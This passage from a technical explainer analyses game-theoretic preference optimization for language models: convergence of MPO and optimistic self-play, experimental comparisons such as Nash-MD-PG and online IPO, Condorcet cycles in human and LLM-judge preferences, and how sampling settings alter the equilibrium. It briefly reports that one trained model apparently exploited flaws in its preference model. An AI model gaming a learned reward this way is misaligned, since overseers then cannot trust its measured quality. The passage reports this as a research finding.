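Each round brings the policy closer to π₀ by at least the distance it moved. In the 0.8 cycle at τ = 0.1, each exact round halves the remaining distance once the policy is near the equilibrium. In the cycle that Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used to test COMAL, about 43% of the distance would remain after each round. A larger τ makes each round easier to solve but increases the number of rounds.

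Moving the reference also removes the protection it provided. With two responses, each round adds (p − 1/2)/τ to the log-odds, so n rounds have the same effect as dividing τ by n. At τ = 0.1, the overrated one-in-a-million response from the earlier example, with an estimated preference of 0.9, reaches a probability of 14% after three rounds and 90% after four.

The convergence theorem for MPO assumes that the initial reference gives every response positive probability and that each round's game is solved exactly, although Wang and colleagues extend it to approximate solutions. (They also describe the unregularized equilibrium as unique, which isn't true in general, but their theorem allows for several.)

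Their implementation is further from the theory. During each round, the policy trains against a frozen copy that also serves as the reference. If a round ran to completion, the result would be the best reply to that copy:

π_{n+1}(y) = π_n(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_n)/τ)/Z.

This is unpenalized self-play with η = 1/τ, and it moves away from the equilibrium in the 0.8 cycle. The convergence proof requires the opponent to change with the policy during the round.

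### Converging without a penalty

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) analyzes a method that needs no reference at all. Optimistic multiplicative weights replaces the win rate in the self-play update with a forecast, P(y ≻ π_t) plus its change since the previous step:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η(2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})))/Z.

In the 0.8 cycle, this small change makes the policy spiral inward instead of outward. The policy gets about 5% closer to the equilibrium with each loop when η = 0.1, and about 7% closer with each step when η = 2.

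The paper proves that, after an initial phase, the current policy converges to an unregularized equilibrium at an exponential rate that depends on the game. The result requires an equilibrium with full support, meaning one that gives every response positive probability, but the equilibrium need not be unique.

That condition is demanding for language models. Every response that an unregularized equilibrium uses must win exactly half the time against it. If the equilibrium had full support, a string of random characters would have to win against it as often as a good answer does. The condition is plausible for a short list of competitive answers, but not for every text a model can produce.

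### What the early experiments found

The first comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are small by current standards. Munos and colleagues trained summarization models with about 770 million parameters for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model from Google, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of trained models.

Nash-MD-PG with a mixture weight of 0.125 beat the RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time and self-play 59.2% of the time. Self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons against RLHF. None of the 13 other models beat Nash-MD-PG with this weight, so the trained models had a Condorcet winner even though the theory allows cycles. A model outside this group might still beat it.

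Munos and colleagues do not claim that their comparison with RLHF is fair, because the methods were trained with different models of human preferences. RLHF used a reward model that matched human judgments on about 76% of test pairs, while the other methods used a preference model that matched them on about 78%. The researchers also used the same training parameters for all the game-based methods instead of tuning each one.

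The same Nash-MD-PG model beat RLHF 76.9% of the time under the preference model used in training, but 59.8% of the time under PaLM 2. A model trained only to beat the reference did so 94% of the time according to PaLM 2, but it lost to RLHF 85% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited flaws in the preference model that showed up against one particular opponent.

Calandriello and colleagues ran a similar summarization test, tuned each method separately and repeated each run with three random seeds. Online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time and online DPO 60.8% of the time. It beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, but that margin was within the variation between seeds. Mixing in the reference therefore gave IPO no clear advantage, although it had helped Nash-MD-PG in the earlier test.

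Online IPO has the same expected gradient as self-play, so a better target equilibrium can't explain its success. It may do well because its updates use both responses in each pair, whereas Nash-MD-PG uses only one, which can make its gradient estimates noisier.

The INPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3. They tested the KL penalty with two sources of training preferences, and a version of GPT-4 judged the benchmark responses. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

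| Source of preferences | KL penalty | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | No | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| Reward model | Yes | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| Preference model | No | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| Preference model | Yes | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

The penalty raised win rates by only 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. A simple win rate near 40% on AlpacaEval's 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so no gain is convincing by itself.

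The reward model's scores can't produce cyclic preferences. With preferences from that model, INPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval, while repeated rounds of DPO scored 28.3%. INPO's advantage therefore didn't come from cyclic preferences, at least in this case.

These runs also departed from the method's theory. For each prompt, the researchers generated eight responses and trained on the best and the worst, but the regression argument requires two independent draws from the current policy. If the preference model favors one response with probability 0.6 and the tournament always records it as the winner, the target for h is 0.5η instead of 0.1η, the same as if the preference were unanimous.

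Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for safety with MPO. After one round, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses in 51.8% of cases and the starting model's in 21.7%. After three rounds, the figures were 79.5% and 9.6%. The rest were ties. A version trained without self-play on the same number of prompts won only 30.1% and lost 15.7%. Keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results. But a moving reference lets the policy move farther from its starting point, so its advantage could come from a weaker overall penalty as much as from a better equilibrium.

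On general ability tests, four rounds of MPO raised the average score of a Llama 3 model from 33.16 to 33.95. COMAL's moving reference also did better, though by a margin within sampling error.

### Newer evidence on the penalty

Tang and colleagues repeated the test of regularization on a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They compared a self-play method with no penalty to the same method with a penalty that is a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. The penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.5% to 35.4%. This gain is much larger than INPO's, but part of it may come from the forward KL divergence, which shortens responses and which INPO doesn't use.

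Together with the INPO results, this is reasonable evidence that a penalty improves training, but not that training reaches the equilibrium. A penalty can also help by preventing unstable updates. In addition, a benchmark compares the model with one fixed opponent, whereas the equilibrium's guarantee covers every opponent.

### Are trained networks at the equilibrium?

A policy's win rate against the reference μ provides a direct test of whether training has reached the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, this win rate equals one half plus τ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the policy and μ, one in each direction.

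Munos and colleagues report a score of 0.981 for self-play against the reference μ under the preference model used in training, at τ = 0.008. They describe this as the payoff with the penalty included, but that payoff could be at most about 1 + τ log τ, or 0.961, even if every pair of responses had a certain winner. The figure is probably an ordinary win rate. If so, and if self-play reached the equilibrium, the two KL divergences between its policy and μ should add up to (0.981 − 0.5)/0.008, or about 60 nats. The published comparisons give win rates but not divergences, so they can't show whether self-play reached the equilibrium.

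In Calandriello and colleagues' experiments, online IPO worked best at τ = 1. An exact equilibrium at τ = 1 can't change the reference model's odds between any two responses by more than a factor of e, because the responses' win rates differ by at most one. Its odds of beating any opponent are therefore at most e times the reference model's.

The trained IPO model beat the reinforcement learning baseline 79.1% of the time, or odds of about 3.8 to 1. If it were at the equilibrium for τ = 1, the reference model would have to beat that baseline at odds of at least 1.4 to 1, or 58% of the time. The reference is very unlikely to do so, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the baseline for its performance against the reference. In a similar experiment by Munos and colleagues, the RLHF baseline beat the reference 99% of the time. The IPO model must therefore have moved much farther from the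 reference than the equilibrium allows.

The comparison between methods also suggests that training did not reach the equilibrium. The best reported τ was 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, which is outside the paper's stated search range, and 1 for IPO. Under a single preference function, the exact equilibrium for a weaker penalty (smaller τ) never loses to the one for a stronger penalty. Yet the IPO model beat the Nash-MD-PG model 62.1% of the time. This result alone isn't conclusive, because the judge differed from the preference model used in training and Nash-MD-PG used a mixture.

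Stopping too early probably doesn't explain the IPO result, because training starts at the reference and the model moved too far from it. The code might average log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, which would make the real penalty much weaker than the stated one. Updates on sampled responses might also greatly change the probabilities of other responses. Calandriello and colleagues selected training runs by their win rate against the baseline, which could favor runs that overshot.

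Developers could check a trained model more directly by sampling many responses to one prompt, estimating each response's win rate against the model, and plotting log(π(y)/μ(y)) against that win rate. At the equilibrium, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/τ. A different slope would mean that the effective penalty differs from the stated one, and widely scattered points would mean that the model isn't at the regularized equilibrium for any τ.

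## Does the randomness of the equilibrium reflect human disagreement?

The randomness of the regularized equilibrium only partly reflects human disagreement. Some of the randomness comes from the KL penalty, which would keep the policy random even if everyone agreed. Preferences force a mixture only when there is no Condorcet winner, and even then the probabilities generally don't match the share of people who favor each response.

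### Two sources of randomness

Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B, and the reference μ gives each a probability of 0.5. The equilibrium odds of A to B are exp(0.5/τ) to one, so the model answers B 12% of the time at τ = 0.25 and 0.7% of the time at τ = 0.1. Everyone prefers A, so this randomness comes entirely from the KL penalty. At τ = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues chose, B would appear about once in 10²⁷ responses. At this τ, a win-rate advantage of three percentage points multiplies the odds by about 43, so noticeable randomness remains mainly between responses with nearly equal win rates, or where the reference strongly favors a less popular response.

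As τ falls to zero, the policy approaches an unregularized equilibrium. A preference cycle may require any mixing that remains, or a tie may merely allow it. Varying τ alone can't distinguish these cases. With a uniform μ, three tied responses each get probability 1/3 at every τ, and so do the three responses in the 0.8 cycle.

The difference appears when μ changes too. The table gives the equilibrium probabilities of responses A, B and C for three sets of preferences. The skewed reference gives these responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, respectively.

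| Preferences | Uniform μ, τ = 0.01 | Skewed μ, τ = 0.1 | Skewed μ, τ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three tie | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 0.8 cycle | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.12, 0.41 | 0.33, 0.31, 0.36 |
| 60% prefer B to A and to C, which tie | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.68, 0.23, 0.09 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |

When the responses tie, the policy matches the reference the developers chose. In the cycle, it approaches 1/3 for each response under either reference as τ falls. In the last row, it is random at τ = 0.1 but almost deterministic at τ = 0.01. To find the mixing that preferences require, developers can therefore lower τ under several references and look for probabilities between zero and one that settle at the same values each time. They can do this without retraining a model by solving the game for a short list of responses using an estimate of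 P, although the list may omit a response that beats all the others.

Preferences sometimes determine only a range for a response's equilibrium probability. In the earlier four-response game with several unregularized equilibria, every equilibrium gives A a probability between 1/4 and 1/3 and B a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. Either C or D can get zero, but not both. The preferences require mixing A and B, and the reference determines where their probabilities fall within these ranges.

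### When preferences force a mixture

If no two responses tie, the unregularized equilibrium is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues add that the mixture must then contain at least three responses. Two aren't enough, because the stronger one would tie with itself and beat the other, so it would win more than half the time against the mixture. The number of responses in the mixture is also odd, unless the margins between them cancel exactly.

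Liu and colleagues also narrow down which responses can appear in the unregularized equilibrium. They sort the responses into ordered groups, so that every response in an earlier group beats every response in a later one. Each group is either a single response or a cycle. The equilibrium uses only the first group, so cycles in later groups don't affect it.

A response in the first group can still get zero probability. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the only equilibrium gives the first three a probability of 1/3 each and the fourth zero. Two-thirds of people prefer the fourth response to the first, but two-thirds also prefer the second to the fourth, and two-thirds prefer the third to the fourth, so the fourth wins only 44% of comparisons against the equilibrium mixture.

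If each person has a consistent ranking, a mixture is forced only when people disagree, because if they all shared one ranking, its top response would be a Condorcet winner. But disagreement doesn't always force a mixture, since a population can be divided on every pair of responses and still have a Condorcet winner.

### How likely is a Condorcet winner?

The main theoretical result is a rate from Liu and colleagues. They assume a fixed panel of m people, each of whom ranks n responses by drawing a ranking independently from a Luce model. In this model, every response has a positive weight. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

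If the weights stay within fixed positive limits as n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three people, this is the 1/√n rate mentioned earlier, and with five it is n^(−2/3). For any even number of people it is 1/n, and large odd panels come close to that rate. The probability still goes to zero if some panel members hold arbitrary rankings, as long as more than ⌈m/2⌉ members follow the model.

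Liu and colleagues conclude that the preference game is likely to preserve minority preferences. But their theorem holds the panel size fixed while the number of responses grows. In the population from which the panel is drawn, a response with weight λ beats one with weight λ' with probability λ/(λ + λ'). This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores equal to log λ, which allows no cycles. If one response has the largest weight, it is the population's Condorcet winner. The panel has cycles because it samples only a few people.

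For example, let one response have twice the weight of every rival, so that two-thirds of the population prefer it to any given rival. On a panel of three, each rival has a 26% chance of beating it, and with enough rivals at least one almost certainly will. On a panel of 1,001 people, each rival's chance is below 10⁻²⁵, so the response would almost certainly beat a million rivals. (Equal weights are an exception. Every pair then ties in the population, so the panel's majorities stay random however large it is.)

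The theorem is informative when the panel is the whole group whose preferences matter, such as a committee of three. In the preference game, P describes a person drawn at random from a population that is usually much larger than a panel. If developers computed the equilibrium from a small panel's majorities, much of its mixing could reflect who happened to be on the panel. Real populations can also have cycles, since no set of Luce weights describes the three groups in the Condorcet paradox, but whether they do is an empirical question.

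### How often do researchers find cycles?

Few studies have directly measured cycles in human judgments of model responses. Finding a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and enough judgments of each pair to establish a majority, which large datasets often lack. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. One of its sources is Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, so a conversation normally has no third answer to complete a cycle. In another source, preferences are inferred from the vote scores of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which can't produce a cycle because each comment has a single score. Jahan and colleagues tested AI judges for cycles but did not test the human labels.

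Preference cycles occur in large human populations. Liu and colleagues cite 2001 work by the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found one in a survey of Danish voters. That cycle was among candidates for office, so it doesn't show how common cycles are among answers to a prompt.

Even suitable data can mislead if researchers count cycles in individual judgments. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. Then 84% prefer A to C, so P has no cycle. But if a different randomly chosen person judges each pair, the three judgments form a cycle 15% of the time. If people are split evenly on all three pairs, this rises to 25%, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles.

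More evidence exists for language models that act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare responses to AlpacaEval benchmark instructions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested a small Llama 3 model on two public preference datasets.

| Judge | Source | Rate of cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0% to 8.5% |
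| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | 10.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9% to 22.9% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison can't then complete a cycle. They probably also left these triples out of the total, which would make their rates higher than if they were calculated as shares of all triples.

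Many of these cycles seem to come from flaws in the judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the 25% rate expected from coin flips. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of two responses changed which one it preferred in at least one of the three comparisons. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order and produced cycles most often when the three competing models were of similar quality. Its cycles were more common where order affected its choices, but some remained where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, which can produce a cycle when the responses are about equally good.

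These cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over prompts. Among 20 language models, they found no three that beat one another in a cycle when the judge saw each pair in both orders. But this doesn't rule out mixed equilibria, because a model's policy can vary by prompt and the preference game has a separate solution for each prompt.

All the judges in the table are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the choices of 20 models in tests based on Quora questions. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Leaving out six models with strong position biases weakened this correlation to −0.60 and the rank correlation to −0.43, which was no longer statistically significant with 14 models.

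*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's choices can come from several competing orderings, each consistent by itself. When researchers pool many of the model's answers, the majority preferences can form a cycle, as they can in a population whose members disagree. The model's competing orderings need not match the ones that divide people.

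If developers train on such a judge's preferences, the equilibrium may be mixed even when no human population would have cyclic preferences. The rate of cycles among triples doesn't measure how often this happens. A hundred responses contain 161,700 triples, so a rate of 5% implies about 8,000 cycles, but all of them could be among responses that lose to a Condorcet winner. The unregularized equilibrium would then be the winner alone.

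### Do the probabilities match people's shares?

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium fits a diverse population better than the optimum of a reward model. Their example has three responses and three types of people:

- Type 1, a share of 1/3 − ε of the population, always prefers y₂ to y₁.
- Type 2, a share of 1/3 + ε/2, always prefers y₁ to y₃.
- Type 3, also a share of 1/3 + ε/2, always prefers y₃ to y₂.

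On the other two pairs, each type chooses at random. In the whole population, y₂ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 − ε/2, while y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 2/3 + ε/4. When ε is between −1/3 and 1/3, these majorities form a cycle.

Suppose three responses form a cycle in which A beats B with probability 1/2 + a, B beats C with probability 1/2 + b, and C beats A with probability 1/2 + c, where the margins a, b and c are positive. A's win rate against a policy π is then 1/2 + aπ(B) − cπ(C). At the unregularized equilibrium this equals 1/2, so π(B)/π(C) = c/a. The same argument for B and C shows that π(A), π(B) and π(C) are proportional to b, c and a. Each response's probability is therefore proportional to the margin between the other two. If C's margin over A grows, for example, the equilibrium gives more probability to B, because B beats C.

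In the population of Munos and colleagues, the margin between y₁ and y₂ is 1/6 − ε/2, and the other two margins are each 1/6 + ε/4. The equilibrium therefore gives y₁ and y₂ probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ probability 1/3 − ε.

A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives y₁ the highest score when ε is positive and y₂ the highest when ε is negative, so without a penalty, the policy that maximizes reward switches from always answering y₂ to always answering y₁ as ε passes zero. When ε rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the equilibrium probability of y₁ rises only from 0.328 to 0.338.

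This contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. When ε is small, the fitted scores of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are about ε, −ε and 0. With a uniform reference and β = 0.05, the value Munos and colleagues used for their RLHF baseline, the same change in ε raises the probability of y₁ under the RLHF optimum from about 0.27 to 0.40. The probability changes more than it does in the game, but it doesn't jump.

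The equilibrium also doesn't give the response each type favors a probability that matches the type's share of the population. At ε = 0.1, type 1 makes up 23% of the population but the response it favors, y₂, gets 38% of the probability, while type 3 makes up 38% and the response it favors, y₃, gets 23%.

The mismatch also occurs when everyone has a full ranking. Suppose 45% of people rank A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B with probability 0.70, B beats C with probability 0.75, and C beats A with probability 0.55.

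| Response | Share who rank it first | Equilibrium probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45% | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 0.1 |
| C | 25% | 0.4 |

More people rank B first than rank C first, but C has four times B's probability in the equilibrium. B's probability is low because C beats A by only a small margin.

The argument from smoothness has limits, because the unregularized equilibrium changes gradually while the cycle lasts but can jump when the cycle ends. Suppose the first group in this population grows at the expense of the third. When the first group reaches 49.9%, A, B and C have equilibrium probabilities of about 0.60, 0.00 and 0.40. At 50.1%, A is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. A positive τ smooths this jump as well.

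With only two responses and no KL penalty, the equilibrium puts all its probability on the response the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium probability of the first response depends on the penalty strength τ and on the share p of people who prefer that response.

| p | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | No penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
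| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1 |

At τ = 0.25, the equilibrium probabilities are close to p for small majorities, but this is a coincidence. The equilibrium log-odds are (p − 1/2)/τ, which is 4(p − 1/2) at this τ. Matching p exactly would require log-odds of logit(p), which is close to 4(p − 1/2) when p is near one half. The match gets worse as the majority grows, and it disappears with a different τ or reference.

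### Can a different payoff match people's preferences?

Shi and colleagues ask whether some other payoff could make the equilibrium proportional. They use a standard called preference matching, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with scores r(y), the target policy is

π*(y) = exp(r(y))/Σ exp(r(y')), summed over all responses y'.

With two responses, this policy gives the first exactly the probability p, so a 49% minority gets 49% of the answers.

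Shi and colleagues prove that, in games without a KL penalty, no payoff that meets the following conditions makes the target policy π* the unique equilibrium for every possible target. The payoff for playing y against a different response y' must be a smooth function f of π*(y)/π*(y'), which is reasonable because comparisons of two responses reveal only their relative scores. Every response must get the same constant payoff C against itself. Neither f nor C may depend on the target policy or on the number of responses, n.

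The reason lies in what a unique equilibrium with full support requires. If the first player uses π*, its payoff must be the same against every response y':

Σ π*(y) f(π*(y)/π*(y')) + C π*(y') = t, summed over all y other than y',

where t doesn't depend on y'. When there are at least five responses, probability can shift between two of them while the rest stay fixed, and the condition must still hold. This restricts f to the form a log x + b + c/x.

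Substituting this form leaves a term −a log π*(y'), which varies with y', so a must be zero. It also leaves π*(y') multiplied by the factor C − b + c(n − 1), which can be zero for every n only if c is zero and C equals b. The payoff is then a constant, and every policy is an equilibrium. Shi and colleagues point out that a suitable payoff exists if it may depend on n, but n, the number of possible responses to a prompt, is enormous and unknown.

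The theorem doesn't cover the regularized game. If the payoff is logit P(y ≻ y'), the penalty strength is 1 and μ is uniform, the regularized equilibrium is exactly π*, which is also the RLHF optimum at β = 1. Adding a penalty can therefore make the equilibrium match human preferences, which no payoff of this kind can do alone. With any other reference μ, the equilibrium is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)), so it matches preferences only after weighting them by the reference.

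Developers also probably shouldn't want preference matching over complete responses. Suppose 99% of people prefer one good response to each of 1,000 equally bad ones. The target policy gives the good response 99 times the weight of each bad one, but with 1,000 bad ones, it produces the good response only 9% of the time. Matching makes more sense for a few distinct positions, each acceptable to some people, than for everything a model could write.

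### Ties and paraphrases

People who split evenly on a two-way issue clearly disagree, yet the regularized equilibrium is then μ, as shown earlier. It would also be μ if nobody cared which response they got. P is one half in both cases, so neither P nor the equilibrium distinguishes conflict from indifference.

More generally, two responses keep their reference proportions whenever they have the same win rate against the equilibrium:

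π(y)/π(y') = μ(y)/μ(y').

This always holds if people judge the two responses alike in every comparison. A tie between them isn't enough when there are other responses, because one may do better against the others.

Paraphrases are the most common example. If people care about an answer's content and not its wording, all its wordings have the same win rate and divide the answer's total probability in the same proportions as in the reference model. If people slightly prefer one wording, its share of that total grows as τ falls, until it has all of it.

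The number of wordings can also affect the balance between answers, if the reference policy μ gives more total probability to answers with more wordings. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and τ is 0.1. If μ gives each answer a total probability of 1/2, A's equilibrium probability is 0.73, however many wordings B has. If instead A has one wording, B has three, and μ gives each of the four texts a probability of 1/4, A's equilibrium probability falls to 0.48, although nobody's preferences have changed. Without the KL penalty, A would get probability 1 in both cases.

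Varied output is poor evidence that a model represents different views. A better test is to group responses by the position they take and split the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness in nats, into the part due to position and the part due to wording. Suppose a policy takes one position with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and expresses each in 1,000 equally likely wordings. The choice of position contributes 0.5 nats and the choice of wording 6.9, so about 93% of the policy's randomness is unrelated to the positions on which people disagree.

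## Does a deployed model really sample from the equilibrium?

A deployed model samples from the equilibrium only if training reached it and the software that runs the model leaves its probabilities unchanged. Plain sampling at temperature 1 meets the second condition. Most other common settings change the distribution, and those that make responses less random usually make the model easier to beat.

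### From responses to tokens

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. For a response y with tokens y₁ to y_N, this chain rule is

π(y) = π(y₁) π(y₂ | y₁) ··· π(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1}).

A server that draws each token from its conditional distribution returns the response y with probability exactly π(y). This probability also accounts for the response's length, because the last token is a marker that ends the response.

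Adding up the fixed-point equation over all responses that begin with the same text s gives the equilibrium's next-token probabilities:

π(v | s) = μ(v | s) E(sv)/E(s),

where v is the next token, sv is the text with v added, and E(s) is the average of exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) over the reference model's completions of s. A token gains probability if the responses it leads to tend to win. The choice between two answers can come down to a single token. If one answer begins with "Yes" and the other with "No", the first token settles which answer the user gets, and the remaining tokens settle only the wording.

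The KL penalty also splits into tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

log(π(y)/μ(y)) = Σ log(π(y_n | y₁, …, y_{n−1})/μ(y_n | y₁, …, y_{n−1})), summed over the tokens.

Averaging over responses drawn from π turns the left side into KL(π, μ) and each term on the right into the average divergence at one token. For example, suppose μ gives two possible first tokens probability 0.5 each, and training shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.37 nats. Training makes the same shift at the second token, but only when the first token is the one that now has probability 0.9. The total is 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.37, or 0.70 nats, which equals the divergence between π and μ over complete responses.

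Munos and colleagues point out that when training adjusts the probability of one token, it can leave out this sum's penalty terms for earlier tokens. The choice of that token can't affect those terms, so leaving them out reduces noise.

### What temperature does

Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

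Suppose A, B and C are one-token answers, and the model gives them probabilities 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, which is the equilibrium for the 0.8 cycle with a skewed reference and τ = 0.1. Sampling at T = 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.55, 0.03 and 0.42. C's win rate against the model rises from 61% to 65%, because the model returns B, which beats C, less often. Greedy decoding always returns A, which loses to C 80% of the time.

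Lowering the temperature may look like lowering τ, since both usually make a policy less random. But raising the equilibrium to the power 1/T gives a policy proportional to

μ(y)^(1/T) exp(P(y ≻ π)/(τT)),

while the equilibrium π' for a penalty of τT is proportional to

μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/(τT)).

Unlike lowering τ, lowering the sampling temperature sharpens the reference policy as well as the preferences, and it leaves the win rates as they were against the old equilibrium. In the cycle, halving τ to 0.05 raises B's probability from 0.12 to 0.21, whereas halving the sampling temperature lowers it to 0.03.

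Lowering τ and lowering the sampling temperature can move the probability of a majority's favorite response in opposite directions. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer a response to which μ gives a probability of only 0.1. Halving τ from 0.1 raises that response's equilibrium probability from 0.23 to 0.45, whereas halving the temperature lowers the probability of sampling it from 0.23 to 0.08. Lowering the temperature makes the model's most common response more common, even if it is common because of the reference and most people prefer something else.

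### Why token temperature differs again

This algebra describes a temperature applied to complete responses, which is the same as ordinary token temperature for one-token answers but not for longer ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature of each token does not sample from the sharpened distribution over complete responses. Token temperature rescales the probabilities at each step without accounting for how sharpening affects later tokens.

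Suppose a model begins its response with "a" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. It begins with "b" 60% of the time and then picks one of ten continuations with equal probability. At T = 0.5, the model starts with "b" 69% of the time under token temperature, but it starts with "a" 82% of the time under whole-response sharpening, because the response that begins with "a" has probability 0.4 and each of the others has only 0.06. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, uses an example of this kind to show that the two methods can favor opposite choices. The gap is smaller in a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), where responses with the less certain beginning get 0.31 of the probability under token temperature and 0.21 under whole-response sharpening.

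Greedy decoding has the same problem. It would choose "b" and then one of the ten continuations, returning a response with probability 0.06 when another has probability 0.4.

If the ten continuations are paraphrases, token temperature is arguably fairer to the answers, because it compares their total probabilities at the first token, so "b" isn't disadvantaged by having many wordings. This works only if the first token determines which answer the model gives. Developers who want whole-response sharpening can't get it exactly without a lot of computation, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing approximate samplers fail to match their target distribution with realistic amounts of compute.

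### Which settings keep the 50% guarantee?

Only an unregularized equilibrium guarantees that no opponent wins more than half the time in ordinary comparisons. The table therefore compares the regularized equilibrium above with an unregularized one. The unregularized equilibrium has probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and comes from the earlier example with a population split 45%, 30% and 25%. Each win rate is that of the best opposing response.

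| Setting | Regularized: A, B, C | Best opposing win rate | Unregularized: A, B, C | Best opposing win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 0.47, 0.12, 0.41 | 61% | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.55, 0.03, 0.42 | 65% | 0.60, 0.02, 0.38 | 52% |
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 80% | 1, 0, 0 | 55% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.54, 0, 0.46 | 66% | 0.56, 0, 0.44 | 53% |
| Best of two, random person judges | 0.39, 0.11, 0.50 | 58% | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 50% |
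| Best of two, majority judges | 0.33, 0.11, 0.56 | 57% | 0.35, 0.09, 0.56 | 57% |

The regularized equilibrium also guarantees a payoff of at least one half, but in the game where the KL penalty applies to both players. No other policy has this guarantee, so any sampling setting that changes the distribution removes it. If a Condorcet winner exists, the unregularized equilibrium always gives that response, and none of these settings changes it.

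**Top-p truncation** keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, discards the rest and rescales. In the table it removes B, and two responses can't form an equilibrium on their own unless they tie. If truncation removes responses with total probability δ, no opponent's win rate can rise by more than δ. This limit is useful for short answers but less so for long ones, because the losses compound across tokens. Discarding 1% of the probability at each of 100 tokens removes 63% of the responses by probability, and top-p at 0.9 can discard up to 10% at every token.

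Truncation may still help a real model, because a trained network only approximates an unregularized equilibrium and some of the tokens it gives low probability are mistakes. The exact equilibrium would contain no bad responses to remove.

**Best-of-n selection** draws n responses and returns the one a judge likes best. With two draws and a randomly chosen person as the judge, the probability of returning y is 2π(y)P(y ≻ π). At an unregularized equilibrium, every response with positive probability has a win rate of one half, so selection leaves the distribution unchanged. At the regularized equilibrium, selection favors responses with higher win rates, much like another small step of training, and in this example it makes the policy harder to beat.

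The guarantee fails if the judge always picks the response that the majority prefers, because a 55% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one. In the unregularized example, C becomes too common, and B beats the resulting mixture 57% of the time. If the judge is a reward model and n is large, the server nearly always returns the top-scoring response. When preferences form a cycle, some other response beats that one.

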